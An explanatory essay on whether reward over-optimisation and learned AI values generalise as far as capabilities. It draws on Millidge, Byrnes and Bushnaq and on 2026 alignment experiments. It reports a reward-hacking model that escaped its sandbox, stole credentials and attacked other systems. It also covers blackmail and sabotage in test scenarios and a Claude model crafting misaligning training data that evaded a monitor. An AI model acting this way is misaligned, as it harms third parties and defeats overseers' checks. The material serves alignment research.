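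The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even across longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

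These results favour Millidge's view of how capable models fail when the objective is sound. But the dispute is about badly specified objectives. The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the tasks' objectives were meaningfully wrong. They worry that a badly specified training objective would cause consistent errors that come to dominate as models become more capable.

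Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this kind at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task). The model went beyond the cheats it had learned. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did this after describing the target as real. In another, it attacked after reading notes from a previous agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

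The model misbehaved consistently. It carried out long sequences of actions that served one end, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. But in tests with no clear grader, and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task. The experiment does not directly test Millidge's planner, because the exploitable rewards shaped the model during training and it did not consult a separate utility function when it acted. It is still strong evidence against the idea that exploited rewards mainly produce noise.

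A milder sign of the same thing comes from OpenAI's alignment blog, which reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, without special prompting. OpenAI regards this as evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, since a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that over-optimisation limits itself.

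Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical version of the commenter's worry. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward $\hat r$, which depends only on outcomes, while the designers care about $r^*$. For the result to be safe on average, the proxy must contain at least this much information about what the designers want:

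$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of true reward when the agent optimises a goal unrelated to the designers' wishes. The divergence compares two weighted coins with those chances of heads, and it grows as arbitrary outcomes get worse. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome is $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

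The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption about a learned function, which is meant to generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, because a whole group of similar outcomes may be unattainable. Anyone who expects values to generalise more broadly can reject that model, but would still have to accept that an agent can competently pursue a flawed function.

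### Uncertainty and quantilisation

In a footnote to the essay, Millidge suggests that an AGI should learn how uncertain its reward model is and use a method such as quantilisation instead of always taking the top-scoring plan. In a later LessWrong comment, under the name beren, he describes over-optimisation as essentially a kind of overfitting, which developers could handle by having the agent represent its uncertainty and act conservatively.

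Knowing that scores are noisy helps an agent when it also knows that some scores are less reliable than others. In the first example above, an agent that understood the noise would halve every score and still choose the same plan. Suppose instead that a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 5 with an error variance of 9. By the formula above, their expected true values are 2.4 and 0.5, so the agent should take the familiar plan.

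The agent needs the right variances for strange plans, but it has little data about them. If it underestimates the error on just a few, the planner will tend to find those. One common approach is to train several reward models and distrust plans on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues note that such ensembles and other pessimistic methods can reduce over-optimisation. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If they all score the camera image instead of the room, they will agree about the photograph, and this method won't detect the error.

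An agent can use quantilisation without knowing where its scores are wrong. It starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of them. No plan can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the ordinary distribution. If a disastrous plan has a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution, an agent that samples from the top 1% will choose it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. In the example with normal errors, the true value of the agent's plan would average about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans.

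The threshold rule that Kwa and colleagues studied amounts to quantilisation, so their theorem applies to quantilisers too. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true value falls back to the average as $q$ becomes very small. Quantilisation also protects less over a series of choices. An agent that samples from the top 10% at each of twenty steps could make a particular sequence up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as it is under the ordinary distribution, so it is much safer to quantilise over whole plans. Even then, the ordinary distribution itself has to be safe.

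Millidge's boldest claim about safeguards is that a well-calibrated agent will become harmless far off distribution. Millidge expects its reward model to be so uncertain there that the agent has almost no preference between actions, and thinks that choosing among them almost uniformly is "almost certainly safe".

An agent with almost no preference between two options does not necessarily choose at random. If it always takes the highest score, it picks the same option every time, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or 100. To choose nearly at random, it must use a rule that turns small differences in score into small differences in probability.

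The options the agent chooses between also matter. Marklund and colleagues support Millidge when the agent chooses at random among basic actions or untrained policies. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would probably just fall over, and a coding agent acting at random on an electricity company's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. In their model, doing serious harm takes competence. But a capable agent that picks an outcome at random and then uses all its skill to bring it about is doing what their model treats as catastrophic. An AGI that chooses uniformly from a list of competent plans is much closer to this agent than to the robot.

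Even random basic actions can be dangerous when an agent already controls something, such as an aircraft in flight. Millidge's claim is plausible for an agent that starts in a safe situation and whose random actions achieve very little. For an agent running important systems, a tested fallback, such as handing control to a person, would be safer than choosing at random.

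## Do values learned from data generalise as far as capabilities?

Whether learned values generalise as far as capabilities depends on whether the system represents them, judges outcomes by them, or acts on them. A system represents values if it contains the information needed to predict what people would approve of. Reward models judge outcomes. A skilled fraudster understands what a victim cares about and can tell which outcome the victim would prefer, but acts to get the victim's money. A system can also represent values well but judge badly by them. For example, a language model may have a good concept of honesty while the reward model attached to it gives high scores to flattery. Millidge's arguments are mostly about representing and judging, while the strongest replies are about acting.

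### The argument from shared architecture

Millidge expects an agent's utility function to generalise about as far as its capabilities if the agent learns both with the same kind of neural network, since both should then run into the same limits. In Millidge's view, pessimists about alignment tend to assume that an aligned utility function will stop working once an AI grows quickly or enters unfamiliar situations. They also assume, usually without saying so, that an unaligned AI's goal will keep working everywhere, which would require a utility oracle.

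He adds that deep learning handles concepts with fuzzy boundaries well, and that GPT-3 already had a decent grasp of common-sense morality. A carefully designed set of examples might then produce a roughly aligned utility function, and developers could correct remaining misunderstandings after deployment with the right data.

Millidge lists several ways that learning values from data could go wrong. An agent may draw the wrong lesson from a limited set of examples. If it keeps learning after deployment, unusual experiences or noise may shift its values. A related problem already occurs in reinforcement learning. An agent that starts out bad at a task gets almost no reward, so its reward model may learn to rate everything as bad, and the agent then never tries the actions that would have worked. In a footnote, Millidge says utility functions might generalise worse than capabilities because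 they are harder to learn or there is too little data about utility. He saw no clear evidence of this in 2022 and thought the shared architecture was evidence against it.

The shared architecture is a good reason to expect a network to predict people's ratings about as well as it predicts other things, but a weaker reason to expect the ratings to be right. Suppose raters approve of a kind of comforting lie because they don't notice it is a lie. The better a network generalises from their ratings, the more reliably it will rate similar lies highly in situations the raters never saw. Text prediction doesn't have this problem, because the next word in the document is the correct answer by definition. More data can fix the raters' mistake, but only if it comes from someone who has noticed the lies.

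### People and evolution

People don't pursue fixed goals either, and they form their values from noisy and incomplete experience. Millidge takes some comfort in the fact that most people still have some empathy and would not destroy humanity for a strange goal. He also thinks people are moderately aligned with what evolution selects for, which is inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on genes. Humans are one of the most reproductively successful species, they generally care about their children, and many people in countries with low birth rates want more children than they have.

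Evolution did this through blind selection, with a genome that carries little information and no control over what each person experiences. Developers can choose an AI's architecture and training data, test it in simulations, and perhaps inspect its internal representations. Millidge admits that controlling the data reliably would require a very good theory of how data shape what a network learns, and that developing one might be as hard as alignment itself.

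Byrnes finds the same history less reassuring. In a 2025 review of the dispute over whether alignment or capabilities generalise further, he imagines a demigod called Ev who shapes early humans in Pleistocene Africa to spread their genes, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Their behaviour fits her aim while she is testing them, but she never makes them want genetic fitness itself. They want other things, such as beautiful views, and later find ways to get them that she did not foresee, like playing a Zelda game instead of climbing a hill.

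Both accounts fit the facts, since parental love has survived large changes in how people live, and so have many drives that no longer contribute much to reproduction. The comparison is less useful when it comes to how well people are aligned with one another, because people share most of their biology. If Byrnes is right that fixed code in the brain supplies compassion, an AI without that code might not learn compassion from the same experiences.

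### The stronger claim

In May 2024, Millidge went further and argued that alignment probably generalises better than capabilities do. A passing remark in a paper on training language models against reward models fitted to human feedback prompted his argument. The researchers conjectured that the reward model usually generalises better than the language model. If they are right, this is a problem for the common story in which an AI starts out aligned, rapidly becomes more capable, and abandons its values.

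Millidge gives five arguments. One is that reward models are small. Developers often attach a single extra layer to a large language model and put little effort into training it. If that is enough to score answers, the large model must already represent most of what is needed to score them. Millidge thinks models learn values with almost no extra training as they learn to predict text, because people write about values so much. Millidge also thinks language models judge ethical questions about as well as people do.

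Three of Millidge's arguments are that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Millidge expects that judging whether a situation is good is likewise much easier than bringing it about. He also thinks that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and that very few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. The third argument is that young children know when things are not going the way they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much to change them.

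The remaining argument is that uncertainty is easier to handle in values than in capabilities. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, which is usually safe, but assuming the worst will not get a bridge built if the AI is unsure how to build one. This argument applies to how an AI acts as well as how it judges, but it only holds if the AI's value judgements already control its actions.

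The small size of reward models is good evidence about how large a model must be to represent human values. It is weaker evidence about how large a model must be to judge reliably when a language model is optimising against it, since larger reward models held up better in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison with proofs works best when the judge has a full description of the outcome. Almost anyone can say that a town with clean water is better than one without. Deciding whether the town should approve a new industrial solvent is harder, because it requires predicting where the solvent will end up. An agent choosing between plans has the same difficulty whenever its world model is wrong.

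Children who know what they want do not necessarily want what their parents want. A misaligned agent could be just as sure of its preferences in new situations.

So none of the five arguments shows how to make an agent act on the human values it represents, and Millidge mostly accepts this. He thinks it is trivial to make a planner pursue a given utility function, but he says he does not completely understand how to instil values in a hybrid agent, especially in the part that acts without planning. This is a large gap because he thinks AGI will most likely be a mostly amortised hybrid.

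### Whether good motives survive new ideas

Byrnes agrees with part of this. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

His doubt is about an AI that comes up with ideas, keeps the ones that hold up, and keeps building on them without limit. Each round gives the AI options and concepts that its training didn't include. A real wish to obey might guide it through every round. But training may have produced a motive that matched obedience only while the AI's options were familiar, as the love of views once matched climbing hills.

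Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism and is sceptical of each. First, people could stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear. People used language models this way in 2025, but he expects this to end once AIs can run the whole process themselves. Second, the AI might apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task, such as designing a protein, and never to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed. Third, developers have tools that Ev lacked, such as interpretability and close supervision, and could try to engineer the AI's motives directly. He leans towards pessimism here too, because those motives would have to survive repeated changes in the AI's concepts.

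A commenter replied that AI models get a far more detailed specification than humans did. Evolution gave people some crude desires, whereas a language model trains on millions of personal stories with other people's reactions to them, on court judgments, and on thousands of philosophy books. The commenter also expected capabilities to grow gradually enough for developers to notice what was missing and add it to the next model's training. Byrnes answered that this assumed away the transition he was worried about. Court judgments help a model represent what people value, but a model can learn this without acquiring those values.

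Byrnes also worries about an AI that does learn to follow human preferences. Governments allow and often fund research on dangerous viruses that, in his view, risks catastrophic leaks out of all proportion to its benefits. An AI that faithfully served those governments would help with the research. To try to talk them out of it, an AI would need a basis for its judgement other than their preferences, and Millidge does not identify one in his 2024 arguments.

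### Errors that correct themselves

Bushnaq, writing at the interpretability company Goodfire AI in August 2026, gives a reason to expect capabilities to generalise further than values even without a long process of invention. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of error, and being smart reduces almost any loss. Suppose developers want a model to memorise weather records but accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still know more than it did before. Even a model that learns to cheat its graders may become smarter by doing so.

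Caring about people has no such general advantage. An AI with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort wondering whether it should be doing ten million calculus problems. Training would then favour an AI with a stranger aim better suited to calculus. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training will select for agreeableness. Bushnaq concludes that developers may be selecting for the wrong thing even in the situations they train on.

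The two kinds of error also differ in what happens to them after training. Suppose a model has learned from its data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in code that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. The model looks for the mistake, finds the bad logarithm and recalculates it without the rule. It has a reason to do this whatever its goals are, because the false rule gets in the way of all of them.

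If developers try to train a model to be nice but their data slightly reward flattery, the model could learn to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this about itself, but this desire doesn't cause any code to fail. Whether the model changes the desire depends on its other desires, and it could just as easily decide to drop the niceness instead.

Bushnaq sees the same difference in people. A rush of adrenaline helps people escape a tiger but not pass a maths test, so they try to stay calm in tests. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and people have mostly felt no need to correct that.

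This would be a problem for Millidge even if the same network learned values and capabilities equally easily, because the difference lies in whether errors are corrected afterwards. The flawed value persists only while nothing corrects it, and Millidge proposes that developers use data to do so. They would first have to notice the flaw, though, and users who enjoy the flattery may not report it. Bushnaq considers an AI that wants to have whatever values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to look for its own faults. But developers would have to instil that wish accurately before it could help them.

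### Shaping language models with data

Several experiments from 2026 test how far developers can shape an AI's values through its training data. All train language models, and none includes a planner that uses a separate utility function. They therefore bear on Millidge's general claim that values come from data, but only indirectly on his claim about a learned function that scores plans.

Millidge suggested in another essay from May 2024 that developers could use very large synthetic datasets for alignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained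 on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for goals such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

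| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the held-out questions. It also persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

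The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same further training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

These results support the idea that values learned from data can generalise, but the questions mostly measure a model's predictions of how an AI assistant would behave. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task in which a worse option would save effort.

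In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked more directly at behaviour. They put models in fictional situations where the AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data of this kind, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

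They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of very different data. In these conversations, the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, but never faced one itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

This is probably the best evidence for Millidge's side, because practice in judging other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted in its own. It also shows that how well training corrects a model's behaviour depends heavily on the data used. The model trained on advice did best in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on near-copies of the test did not improve the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude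 Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But the models they trained on such documents still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. So a model can learn a description of good values without fully adopting them.

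The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving. This is encouraging, but it does little to address Bushnaq's worry about calculus, because the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

Correcting faults with training data looks fairly practical when developers can already measure them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy, through further training that preserved the models' capabilities. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and produced safer behaviour in a multi-turn audit. Bushnaq's flatterer would be harder to correct if nobody had thought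 to test for psychological dependence.

New data can also damage a model's values without looking harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The monitor is one of several defences, and real data would rarely be so carefully designed to evade it. But developers cannot just discard fiction, because stories improved the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. If an AGI keeps learning after deployment, developers will need to check both its new training data and how its behaviour changes.
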